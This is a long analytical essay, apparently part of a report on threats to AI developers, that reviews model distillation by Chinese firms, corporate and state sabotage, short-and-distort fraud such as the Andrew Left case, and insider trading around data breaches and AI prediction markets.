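In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many prompts and trains its own weaker model to produce similar replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model breaks the terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The weights never leave the victim's servers, so measures that guard the weights would not prevent distillation.

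The figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily generate, so an individual account might not have looked suspicious. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the traffic.

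No court has tested these claims. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has argued for tighter limits on exports of AI chips to China, so it had reasons to publicise them. But it could also see the accounts and the prompts, which outsiders could not. The broad accusation is probably correct, but the companies' exact intentions and how much their models improved are much less certain.

This is a serious incident if a model's abilities count as core technology. They probably should, at least when a competitor extracts them on this scale, although some would say the companies merely bought answers under false names.

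The companies want to profit indirectly by improving their products. The White House has described Chinese distillation as industrial in scale and promised to share intelligence with American developers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026). The White House thus presents distillation as a matter of national rivalry, but a company can help its country catch up without the government asking it to.

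No public evidence shows what the individual engineers stood to gain. Presumably they drew their normal salaries and saw the querying as part of the job. They would have lacked the kinds of signs that insider-threat programmes look for, such as a grievance against Anthropic, debts to pay off or a sense of doing wrong.

### Setting a rival back: three cases from other fields

Documented cases of sabotaging a rival are rare, but easier to find outside AI. In the clearest one, a senior official at Cellcom, a Liberian telecoms company, hired the British hacker Daniel Kaye to attack its competitor Lonestar for up to $10,000 a month. Kaye flooded Lonestar's network with traffic, at first using rented tools and, from September 2016, his own network of hijacked devices such as security cameras. That November, the volume of traffic disrupted internet access across Liberia. Lonestar spent about $600,000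 on countermeasures and lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue as customers left. In January 2019, a London court sentenced Kaye to two years and eight months in prison.

Kaye's motive was direct gain. He had no quarrel with Lonestar and would not have profited if its customers had left. The Cellcom official who paid him acted out of rivalry, but prosecutors did not suggest that the company itself knew.

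By late 2016 Liberia had essentially two big mobile networks, so customers who left Lonestar had only one obvious alternative. The fee for the attacks, $10,000 a month, was tiny compared with the damage. A year of attacks cost $120,000, less than one engineer at an AI developer earns in a year. An AI company that sells access to its models also loses business when its service fails, but its customers can switch to any of several competitors, so whoever paid for the attack would get only some of them.

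Chris Correa, who worked for the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, mostly took information from the Houston Astros, though his case is often described as sabotage. A colleague leaving for the Astros handed in his laptop and its password, and Correa guessed that the man would use a similar password in his new job. In 2013 and 2014, Correa read the Astros' notes on players during the annual draft and on the last day for trades. He said he had been checking whether former colleagues had taken the Cardinals' data. Prosecutors replied that what he looked at matched his own work. In 2016 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

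Correa received no payment for the intrusion, although the Cardinals promoted him to scouting director in December 2014. He gained a better record in a job where decisions are easy to compare. He also expressed a grievance, claiming that he was looking for stolen property. In June 2014 somebody published the Astros' private notes on trade talks, which set the team back by embarrassing it in front of the clubs it had to bargain with. The charges against Correa did not cover the leak.

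Over several months in 2009 and 2010, Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in a cancer laboratory at the University of Michigan, ruined experiments by a graduate student, Heather Ames, without stealing anything. Among other things, he added alcohol to the liquid in which she grew her cells. When she reported that somebody was tampering with her work, the police first suspected her and gave her a lie-detector test. Hidden cameras then recorded Bhrigu at her cell cultures. He confessed and said he had wanted to slow her down. He pleaded guilty to destroying property, and the US Office of Research Integrity later found that he had committed research misconduct.

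Bhrigu had almost no financial motive. Ames's failures could only make him look better by comparison, without improving his own results or earning him anything. He spoke of the pressure he had felt since moving from a smaller university. His case is also the most similar to the one at ByteDance, where rivalry over chips is one possible explanation. An AI developer has many researchers whose careers depend on whose experiment works first, and they usually have access to the same machines.

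Kaye began with rented tools, Correa guessed a password and Bhrigu had a key to the laboratory. Similar acts against an AI developer with ordinary security would not require a state's resources.

### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

States can spend more than Cellcom's official did, and some writers expect them to. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that a state which saw a rival close to AI far beyond human ability would fear that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either outcome would be bad enough to justify sabotage, beginning with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since each state knows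 this, none should dare to race for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

This is sabotage with a nonmonetary motive, and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from it. It also avoids the problem of the third company, because a state that fears domination by any rival gains from delaying the leader even if it doesn't come first itself.

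Two of the main objections in Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), are practical. A state can see a missile launch but may not be able to tell how close a rival's laboratory is to a breakthrough, particularly if the decisive step is an idea rather than a building. Sabotage may also achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one, perhaps in another data centre. The attacker would then have to strike repeatedly, with a growing risk of retaliation.

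Defenders of the theory can answer that states already spy on AI companies, that the largest data centres are visible from space, and that a threat only has to be credible enough to make a rival hesitate. The first two answers are good, but the third is weaker, because a government that believes it is months from a decisive lead may go ahead despite the threat.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of one state sabotaging another's leading AI project. The nearest event was in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. But that was part of a war, and the buildings ran general cloud services for banks and other businesses. The attack showed that a state will hit data centres, but not that it would do so to slow down AI. States do try to slow each other's AI development by lawful means. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI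 chips to China since 2022, at least partly for this reason.

The absence of a known case may be weak evidence that no one has sabotaged a training run. The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made Iran's uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Outsiders discovered it in 2010, probably years after the operation began, and only because it had spread beyond the plant. Sabotage of a training run could be at least as well hidden, and the victim might prefer to keep quiet.

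Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a state had already sabotaged a leading AI project, and that half of such operations would have become public by now. The lack of a public case should reduce their estimate to about 5%, so it is evidence against the claim, but not very strong. It also can't settle the argument about deterrence, because we would have seen the same thing so far whether states were deterred from racing or nobody was willing to sabotage.

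Incentives are a better reason to think that theft by states is the more urgent problem today. A state that is behind and can copy the leader's methods has little to gain from sabotaging the leader. Sabotage could become more attractive if developers became secure enough to stop the copying, or if the leader came so close to a decisive advantage that catching up no longer seemed possible. A developer that secures its weights and methods against theft should therefore protect its training runs from sabotage at the same time.

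## Short-and-distort: what the enforcement record shows

Short-and-distort means betting against a company and then spreading false or misleading claims to push its share price down. It takes only a brokerage account and an audience, whereas Ding needed access to Google's files and Kaye needed a network of hijacked devices. Prosecutors have brought very few short-and-distort cases, and the most important one was mainly about something other than false claims.

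### A bet, a statement, a fall and an exit

A complete scheme has four elements: a bet that gains if the price drops, a misleading statement, a fall in the price, and an exit before the price recovers. Suppose a trader sells short 10,000 shares of a robotics company at $50 and then posts that its largest customer has cancelled. The price drops to $44, and she makes $60,000 by buying the shares back within the hour. The next morning the company denies the story, and the price returns to $50.

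An honest short seller who publishes research also bets first, then publishes, and profits if the price falls. But she has reasonable grounds for what she writes and doesn't mislead readers about her own trades. If she is right, the price should stay down, because investors have learned something true. A short seller who publishes nothing profits only if other people come to share his opinion.

Closing a short position quickly is weak evidence of dishonesty. Honest short sellers also like to get out early, because the potential loss on a short sale is unlimited. Investigators can therefore seldom tell a manipulator from a researcher by brokerage records alone. They need to know what the trader believed, which usually means reading private messages.

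How far the share price falls and when the trader closes his position determine his profit, but neither is needed to establish his motive. Someone who bet against a stock and spread a lie about the company was seeking indirect profit even if the market ignored him.

### United States v. Left

Andrew Left published opinions about companies under the name Citron Research and often appeared on business television. He built his following with well-timed warnings about the Chinese property company Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). On June 1, 2026, after a three-week trial, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, one for running a securities fraud scheme and 12 for securities fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M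 Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* puts his profits at more than $21 million.

Left would take a position in a company, often with options that expired within five trading days, and place orders to close it automatically at a certain price. He then posted his opinion, frequently with an extreme target price, and usually closed the position within hours. The table gives examples from the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026).

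| Company | Bet | Price when he posted | His published target | Exit | Alleged profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2018 | Rise | $266 | None in the post | 81% by the next day's close | $6.6 million |
| Nvidia, November 2018 | Rise | $144 | $165 | All within two hours | $930,000 |
| Twitter, December 2018 | Fall | $31 | $20 | All within one trading day | $2 million |
| American Airlines, June 2020 | Fall | $20 | $10 | All within 43 minutes | $340,000 |
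| Palantir, November 2020 | Fall | $31 | $20 | All by the next trading day | $800,000 |
| XL Fleet, December 2020 | Rise | $25 | $60 | All within one trading day | $2.7 million |

The officials' label for the scheme, short-and-distort, does not fit it very well, because most of the alleged profit came from bets that a stock would rise. The indictment gives a profit for 12 trades, totaling about $16.7 million. Roughly $12 million of that came from six trades in which Left praised the company and bet on a rise, including $6.6 million from Tesla. The indictment gives no profit for two other bets on a fall, against the cannabis company Cronos and the food company Beyond Meat. Even if those two made $3 million, bets on a rise would still account for most of the profit. The jury acquitted Left over his trades in four companies, so not every alleged profit was criminal.

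The Nvidia trade shows how briefly a post could move the share price. On the morning of the trade, Left asked a portfolio manager whether he wanted to "make some fast money" and told him to put together an argument from other analysts' notes. According to *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California), the shares stood at $143.64 when Left posted, closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

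Some of the evidence concerned what Left said about his own trades. In August 2018 he called Cronos overhyped, raised "possible securities fraud" and set a price target of $3.50 when the shares were at $11.50. That evening a television host asked whether he was still betting as heavily against the company. Left replied that he had closed only a small part of his position, but he had closed more than 60% of it. In January 2019 he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestable", closed his position within 82 minutes, deleted the post and wrote that he was watching from the sidelines.

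Prosecutors also said Left hid payments from hedge funds. One fund made more than $3.8 million by trading around his attacks on two cannabis companies, and Left's share was more than $1.1 million. The money reached him through an intermediary, with false consulting invoices to support the payments. He had publicly criticised another short seller for taking a share of a hedge fund's profits. Left also sent journalists letters addressed to investors in his own fund, which had no outside investors.

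### Fraud without a false report

The government called Left's offence scalping, which means recommending a trade to the public while secretly planning to do the opposite. The prosecution did not depend on showing that his reports were untrue. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that regulators later scrutinised some of his targets for fraud. It calls the verdict the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on how he traded.

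The case against Left relied on the legal rule against half-truths. Commentators have no general duty to reveal their trades, but those who discuss a position must not mislead by leaving out facts. Left's reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. The prosecution replied that Left wrote that he "may" trade when he knew that he would, as Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter writer who attended most of the trial, summarized it in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

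Left testified that he had never made a comment he didn't believe and that no law set a minimum time to hold a position. His lawyers argued that making him reveal his plans would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. They also argued that his readers had lost no property, since they received the shares they paid for. The trial court rejected these arguments. After the verdict, Left told Semafor that people did not understand how important the case was to free speech, and asked whether he or Elon Musk was in a better position to manipulate Tesla's shares.

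Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, has a narrower objection. He thinks Judge Virginia Phillips's jury instruction on half-truths came from a Supreme Court case about documents companies file when they sell shares. Left was not selling his own company's shares and, in Block's view, owed nothing to people who read financial posts on Twitter.

The free-speech objection is strongest for the target prices. A person can sincerely believe that a share is worth $20 and still take a profit at $28 because the price might rebound first, so a target price does not reliably show how long its author plans to hold. The objection is much weaker for the Cronos interview, where Left gave a false answer to a direct question about his trades. Stockbrokers and company directors have never had a constitutional right to mislead investors like that, and it is hard to see why a commentator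 should.

Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". That would be a loss, since short sellers have exposed frauds that auditors and regulators missed. So far, though, they seem mostly to have rewritten their disclaimers. Muddy Waters, which used to warn that it would begin closing a substantial majority of its position on publication, has added "possibly all". Such a warning costs almost nothing, but fear of prosecution may cost activist short sellers funding. Some investors are waiting for the appeal before they decide whether to keep money with them.

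The verdict also suggests that such cases are hard to prove, and much harder when the manipulator never writes down his plans. Left wrote to a contact that trading against small investors was like taking "candy from a baby". In Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), lawyers from Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the government used private messages as evidence of intent in this case and two similar ones.

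The jurors filled in an outdated form and convicted Left on an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, which had never been part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). Law360's *USA v. Left* records that Phillips had removed that count in May because it belonged in a Florida court. Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial over the error.

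Phillips scheduled sentencing for August 31, 2026. The most serious count carries a maximum of 25 years. The date had not changed as of August 25, so the mistrial request had apparently not succeeded by then. No report of a sentence seems to have appeared by early December, so the hearing may have been postponed. Left plans to appeal after sentencing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also sued him and Citron in civil court.

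### The other cases

The rest of the record is short and varied.

| Case | Allegation | Profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Jakob, 2000 | Fake press release about Emulex, a maker of network equipment | About $240,000 | Guilty plea; 44 months in prison |
| Paul Berliner, 2008 | False rumour, sent by instant message, that a takeover of Alliance Data Systems was in trouble | About $26,000 | Settled with the SEC; repaid the profit and a $130,000 penalty |
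| James Craig, 2015 | False posts from Twitter accounts that imitated Muddy Waters and Citron | About $100 | SEC lawsuit and US indictment; he lived in Scotland |
| Gregory Lemelson, 2018 | Misleading statements about Ligand, a drug company | $1.3 million, according to the SEC | Jury found three statements misleading but no wider scheme; $160,000 penalty |
| Anson Funds, 2024 | Hid from its own investors that it shared trading profits with a publisher of short reports | Not stated; paid the publisher about $1.1 million | Settled with the SEC for $2.25 million |

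Jakob's case is the purest example. He was 23, had bet against Emulex and was losing badly because the price had risen. He had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases, and used his knowledge of its procedures to publish a fake release announcing that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the SEC was investigating the accounts. The shares lost about 60% of their value within minutes, wiping out roughly $2.2 billion of market value before the exchange stopped trading. Jakob closed his bet and then bought shares for the rebound, making about $1 for every $9,000 of market value lost.

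Craig made even less, about $100, although shares in one of his targets, the audio technology company Audience, fell 28% before the exchange halted trading. Both cases show that a rumour can do serious harm even when the person who starts it has very little money, so a security team can't infer from a small profit that the attack was small.

Anson's case differs from the others because the SEC did not accuse it of lying about the companies it bet against. According to the SEC's order, payments passed through an intermediary on false invoices, an arrangement that closely resembles the one alleged in Left's indictment.

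The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the year to September 2024. The two prominent ones about short reports were the Anson settlement and the suit against Left. That is about one action in 300, in a busy year for such cases. In many years there seem to have been none. Either the practice is rare or the authorities seldom catch it.

### Mitts's estimate of what goes undetected

The best-known attempt to choose between those explanations is *Short and Distort* (2020) by Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University. He studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where anybody can submit investment articles.

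Mitts reasoned that a stock's price should stay down after a true attack and recover after a false one. He compared the pseudonymous articles with similar ones whose authors used their real names. After the pseudonymous attacks, prices dropped and then recovered sharply. He also found unusual options trading around the articles, consistent with someone betting in advance that the price would fall. He then compared writing styles statistically to look for authors using several names. Some authors seemed to build trust under one pseudonym, lose it after a bad call and start again under another.

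He put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, or about $11.7 million per attack. This is the temporary loss in the companies' market value and is a poor guide to anyone's profit. If manipulators captured as small a share as Jakob did, they would have made about $2 million in total over eight years. With well-timed options, they could have made far more.

In a rebuttal to the study, *Distorting the Shorts*, Block of Muddy Waters argued that the data did not support the conclusion and pointed to Mitts's paid consulting for companies in disputes with short sellers. The consulting is a good reason to check the work carefully, but Block also has a financial interest, and neither man's income can explain why prices recovered.

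A price recovery can have innocent explanations. An honest author may be wrong, so the price drops and then recovers as investors read the company's reply. Investors may also overreact to sincere articles by unknown writers. Critics also have good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as a job in the same industry or fear of a lawsuit. The options trading is harder to explain innocently, but Mitts could see only the total volume of trading, not the traders' names, so he could not show that an author, or anyone the author had tipped off, had placed the bets.

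The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some of the attacks were manipulative, but it does not reliably show how many. The sample contains about 215 attacks a year from a single website. If even one in 20 was manipulative, that would be about 11 a year, whereas prosecutions and lawsuits have averaged well under one a year since 2000.

Its design would also have missed Left, because he published as Citron Research on Twitter and his own website, and his readers knew who was behind it. Mitts used named authors as the honest comparison group, which could include other manipulators who depend on a known reputation. If so, the difference between the groups understates the problem. The design would also miss a lie that investors never discover, because the price would not recover.

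### St. Jude Medical: real flaws, disclosed for profit

In 2016 a small security company called MedSec found weaknesses in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, and in the home transmitters that send data from them. Researchers who find such flaws normally tell the manufacturer first and give it time to fix them. MedSec instead took its findings to the short seller Muddy Waters, which agreed to give it a share of the profits from a bet against St. Jude. Muddy Waters published the findings on August 25, and St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower.

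St. Jude called the report false and sued. University of Michigan researchers also doubted one of its demonstrations, because the error messages it presented as signs of a crash could appear on a normally working device that wasn't connected to a patient. In January 2017, however, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that an attacker could exploit flaws in the home transmitter to drain a device's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. St. Jude released a fix the same day. That August, the agency announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers. It knew of no attack that had harmed a patient.

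In this case, Muddy Waters bet against the stock and the price fell, but it had disclosed its position and the central claim was true. On the public evidence, this was short research with an unusual source, not short-and-distort, even if one demonstration was overstated.

It may still have been wrong to publicize the flaws without first reporting them to St. Jude. Patients heard that their implants were vulnerable months before a fix existed, although Muddy Waters left out the details an attacker would need. MedSec replied that St. Jude had a history of neglecting security and would have ignored a private report. The later fixes suggest that public pressure worked, but they don't show that a private report would have failed, since MedSec didn't try one.

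Judged by the conditions for whistleblowing, MedSec did well on truth and danger but badly on its choice of recipient. It was motivated at least partly by indirect profit, but its disclosure probably made the devices safer. Someone who found a way to extract customers' private conversations from a publicly traded AI developer's chatbot could make the same arrangement with a fund. Researchers have less reason to make such a deal if the developer pays well and responds quickly when they report flaws.

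### How exposed AI developers are

Investors can now bet against a wider range of leading AI developers. Until 2026, they had to bet against a very large company such as Alphabet or Meta, whose shares would seldom move far on a rumour about one AI model.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Listed companies that could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, nine days after an amended S-1, the registration document for a share sale | Amazon and Alphabet, which own stakes |
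| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed since 2004 | Not needed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | Not needed |
| OpenAI | Apparently still private | Microsoft and SoftBank, which own stakes; Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply computing |
| ByteDance | Apparently still private | No close substitute |
| MiniMax and Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong since January | Not needed |

Anthropic is now the most direct target. It sold well under a tenth of its shares, but the sale was so large that a manipulator with an ordinary budget should be able to find shares to borrow. MiniMax and Zhipu are far smaller, and it usually takes less money to move a smaller company's share price.

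A manipulator using a partner's shares as a stand-in for a private developer would choose a partner that gets a large share of its value from the developer. If a rumour cut the value of a hypothetical $800 billion developer by 10%, an investment company worth $200 billion that owned a tenth of the developer would lose $8 billion, or 4% of its value. A software company worth $3 trillion that owned a quarter would lose $20 billion, but only 0.7% of its value.

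News about one developer can also move the shares of a company that has no stake in it. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, after investors noticed a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model was real, though many investors probably misjudged what it meant for chip sales. A false claim about a breakthrough might have a similar effect for an hour or two.

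No enforcement case so far seems to involve a false rumour meant to push down an AI developer's shares. The closest examples are Left's trades in Nvidia and Facebook (now Meta), but he praised both companies. The lack of cases is little reassurance, because most listings of AI developers are so recent.

AI developers may be easier to lie about than Emulex was. Emulex's chief executive could disprove the rumour by answering the telephone, and the price recovered the same day. Suppose an anonymous post claims that a foreign state has copied a developer's newest model weights. The security team might need days to be confident that nothing had happened, and outsiders would have to trust its conclusion. Someone holding options that expire on Friday would need the doubt to last only until then. Developers could shorten the period of doubt by arranging in advance for an outside investigator to check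 such claims and publish the findings.

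## Damaging a company, or using its secrets, to win a bet

Andrew Left moved share prices with words. Market profit can also motivate someone to damage a company and bet that its shares will fall, to steal unpublished news and trade on it, or to trade on secrets learned at work. Only the first of these requires harming the company. Someone who knows next week's profit figure can make money whether it is good or bad, and would usually prefer that the company didn't notice.

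### Roger Duronio and UBS PaineWebber

The best-documented case of sabotage to win a bet was also motivated by revenge. Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber, an American brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS. He expected an annual bonus of $50,000 but received $32,500. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006), he resigned on February 22, 2002, and walked straight from the office to his broker. The broker testified that Duronio was angry and said something like "God knows what I can do to get even". A second broker warned him that his plan was risky, but Duronio insisted on betting $20,000 that UBS shares would fall sharply within days.

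He had also planted a logic bomb, a program that stays hidden until a set moment and then does damage. It went off at 9:30 a.m. on March 4 and began deleting files on about 1,000 of the brokerage's computers. Assessing and repairing the damage cost more than $3 million.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002) reports that Duronio paid $21,762 for 318 put option contracts, all due to expire on March 15. Each contract covered 100 shares, so he paid about 68 cents a share for the right to sell 31,800 shares. If UBS shares had finished $5 below the price fixed in the options, he would have made about $137,000. But the share price held, and he lost his whole stake, which trial testimony put at $23,000. UBS was worth tens of billions of dollars, so a $3 million repair bill at one subsidiary gave investors little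 reason to sell.

In July 2006 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud but acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution.

The chief prosecutor blamed "misplaced vengeance and greed", which leaves open which of the two mattered more.

There is a good case that grievance motivated him. Witnesses described his anger about pay, and he had complained about it repeatedly. The indictment also says that he began building the program around November 2001, and he bought the options in February and March 2002. He therefore seems to have started the program before placing the bet, but this is weak evidence of grievance because anyone planning to use short-dated options would buy them late.

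The case for profit as a motive is stronger than it first looks. Duronio's grievance was about money, and "get even" can mean recovering a loss as well as hurting someone. He staked more on the options than the $17,500 missing from his bonus. If he had wanted only revenge, he could have set off the bomb without placing a bet that left two brokers able to testify against him. The November date also slightly weakens the simplest revenge explanation, since he apparently started work on the bomb before he received the disappointing bonus.

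He would probably still have planted the bomb if nobody had been willing to sell him put options, and he probably would not have attacked his employer just to profit from options if UBS had paid him $50,000. These guesses suggest that grievance was his main motive and indirect profit a real but secondary one. His conviction for securities fraud is compatible with this, because the jury had to decide whether he had tried to profit from the damage, not whether profit mattered most to him.

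A coder who disagreed about Duronio's main motive might leave his case out entirely. Keeney and colleagues excluded cases whose main motive was financial gain, so under their rule he is either recorded as a vengeful saboteur or omitted. Recording only the grievance would also hide one of the few proven examples of sabotage combined with a bet on the share price.

### The Borussia Dortmund bus

On April 11, 2017, Sergei W., whose surname the German press withheld, set off roadside bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, as it drove to a Champions League match. The explosion seriously injured the defender Marc Bartra's forearm. W. had no known quarrel with the club, but he had bought put options on its shares, partly with borrowed money. He stood to gain more than half a million euros if the price dropped severely, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker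 handed 14-year sentence* (2018).

W. admitted building and setting off the bombs but said he had meant only to spread fear and bring down the share price. The court convicted him on 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, though prosecutors had asked for a life sentence.

The first evidence of motive was a letter that claimed the attack for Islamist extremists and demanded that Germany withdraw its military aircraft from the campaign in Syria. Police found copies of it near the scene. Investigators soon doubted that the letter was genuine, and ten days after the attack they arrested W., whose options purchases had drawn suspicion. Anyone who classified the attack in its first week from the letter alone would have called it ideological.

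An attacker can therefore fake a motive, and an anonymous letter is an easy way to do it. Checking whom the message incriminates can help detect this. The Dortmund letter directed suspicion at other people. The document that police found on Daniel Moreno-Gama after the attack on Sam Altman's home is much better evidence of what he wanted, because it directed suspicion at him.

After an attack on a listed AI developer, investigators should look at recent bets against its shares, even if somebody has claimed the attack in the name of a cause. Regulators can obtain brokerage records, and the check would take little effort. In the Dortmund case, W. had never worked for the club, so a programme to identify resentful employees would not have found him.

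### DarkSide's offer to short sellers

Criminals who have broken into a company know things its investors don't. SC Magazine reported that DarkSide, a ransomware group, offered to share such information in a statement dated April 20, 2021. Ransomware groups encrypt or steal a victim's files and demand payment. DarkSide wrote that it was "ready to provide information before the publication" if a listed company refused to pay, so that traders could profit as the shares fell.

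An analyst quoted in The Record's *Ransomware gang wants to short the stock price of their victims* said DarkSide was the first ransomware group to make such an offer formally. The offer was also a threat to companies that were deciding whether to pay. Allan Liska, a security researcher, thought fewer victims were paying and that gangs needed new ways to pressure them. He doubted that this one would work, since most companies' shares dipped only slightly and briefly after a ransomware attack. A trader who accepted would also have risked an investigation for a small gain.

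There seems to be no public record of anyone accepting the offer. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that by May 14 the group had announced it was closing, saying it had lost its servers and cryptocurrency. That week its software had caused a six-day shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier.

DarkSide mainly sought direct gain through ransoms and used the share price as leverage, so the episode is weak evidence that ransomware groups want to trade. It does suggest that a developer preparing to list its shares should expect extortionists to mention those shares.

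### Vladislav Klyushin and the stolen earnings reports

Stealing news and trading on it has been far more profitable than any proven case of sabotaging a company to win a bet. Vladislav Klyushin owned a Moscow company that tested clients' computer security. Between 2018 and 2020, he and his associates broke into two American filing agents, firms that submit companies' financial reports to the SEC. They read the unpublished results of hundreds of companies, including Tesla, Roku and Snap, and traded on them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* puts the proceeds at about $93 million.

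They made close to $100 million on trades around earnings reports, from investments of roughly $9 million, and lost almost $10 million on their other trades. They traded around more than 2,000 earnings announcements, and the two agents had filed the reports for over 97% of them. A witness put the odds of such a pattern arising by chance at less than one in a trillion.

In September 2023, a court sentenced Klyushin to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $34 million. His four alleged associates were still at large then. The United States returned Klyushin to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

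The scheme did not depend on harming the companies whose results he read, and many of their shares presumably rose. The filing agents had to spend more than $8 million, but that was a side effect. He could read Tesla's results without breaking into Tesla's network. An AI developer with listed shares is now exposed in the same way through its lawyers, auditors and filing agents, even if its own network is secure.

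### Trading before a breach becomes public

Klyushin's case began with identifiable people and their trades, but researchers looking for the same behaviour across the whole market have to do so without knowing who the traders are. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) compared listed companies that announced a breach with similar companies that had not suffered one. If traders know nothing in advance, options on the two groups should trade much alike before the announcement. The paper instead found significant abnormalities in the hacked companies' options, consistent with some traders having early notice.

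Piccotti and Wang (2019), in *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, found two periods of apparent informed trading, beginning roughly nine months and three months before a breach was announced. Trading in put options rose, as did the number of contracts outstanding and the ratio of puts to call options, which gain when a share price rises. Hackers may have known about the breach at the earlier point and company staff by the later one, but the trading data cannot confirm this.

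Court cases show that staff sometimes trade on knowledge of an undisclosed breach. Before the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a huge breach in September 2017, a software engineer who had never before traded Equifax options bought puts and made more than $75,000. A senior technology manager sold his shares and avoided a loss of more than $117,000. Both pleaded guilty to insider trading, but neither was involved in the hack.

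The law firm Freshfields pointed out in a comment on a study of this kind that the hacker always knows about the breach too, unless it was an accident. As in Mitts's study of pseudonymous articles, the data do not identify the traders, and innocent explanations remain possible. A badly run company might both neglect its security and attract sceptical investors, and matching it with a company of similar size would not remove that difference. Still, two teams found similar patterns, and the Equifax cases prove that at least some of this trading happens. It is reasonable to conclude that people trade on undisclosed breaches, but not that they cause breaches in order to trade, because an employee who merely hears about a breach would leave the same trace in the data.

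A later paper shows how badly such inferences can go wrong. In "Trading on Terror", Mitts and Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner, argued that traders had known about Hamas's attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, and had bet against Israeli shares. They first estimated the profit on Bank Leumi shares at 3.2 billion shekels, or about $865 million. But Tel Aviv share prices are in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel, so the correct figure was about $8.6 million, according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*.

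Mitts and Jackson corrected the figure and stood by the rest. Short selling had risen sharply, and they thought ordinary market making could not explain it, because market makers would soon have bought shares to offset the sales. Israel's securities regulator acknowledged the short sales but found nothing suspicious. An executive at the Tel Aviv exchange said a short seller there must sign a share-lending agreement, so the regulator could identify anyone acting for Hamas. A pseudonymous short seller said funds tracking several other countries had shown almost the same level of short selling at the time.

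The hundredfold error does not refute the claim that somebody knew, but it removes most of what made the claim striking. The regulator, unlike the professors, could also see who was trading. More generally, searching for odd trades after a shocking event can turn up some by chance. If a share has an unusual spike in short selling on one trading day in 50, the chance of at least one spike in any given five-day week is about 10%. A researcher who checks 20 such shares, each varying independently, has an 87% chance of finding at least one spike that week. Anyone who examines the trading that preceded an attack on an AI developer should decide which shares and dates to check before looking at the data.

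### Prediction markets and AI developers' secrets

The trading most clearly connected to AI developers takes place on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, such as the release of a new model by a certain date. An employee who knows the release date can buy the right contract even if the company is not publicly traded.

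In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Wired called it the first confirmed firing of this kind at a large technology company. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

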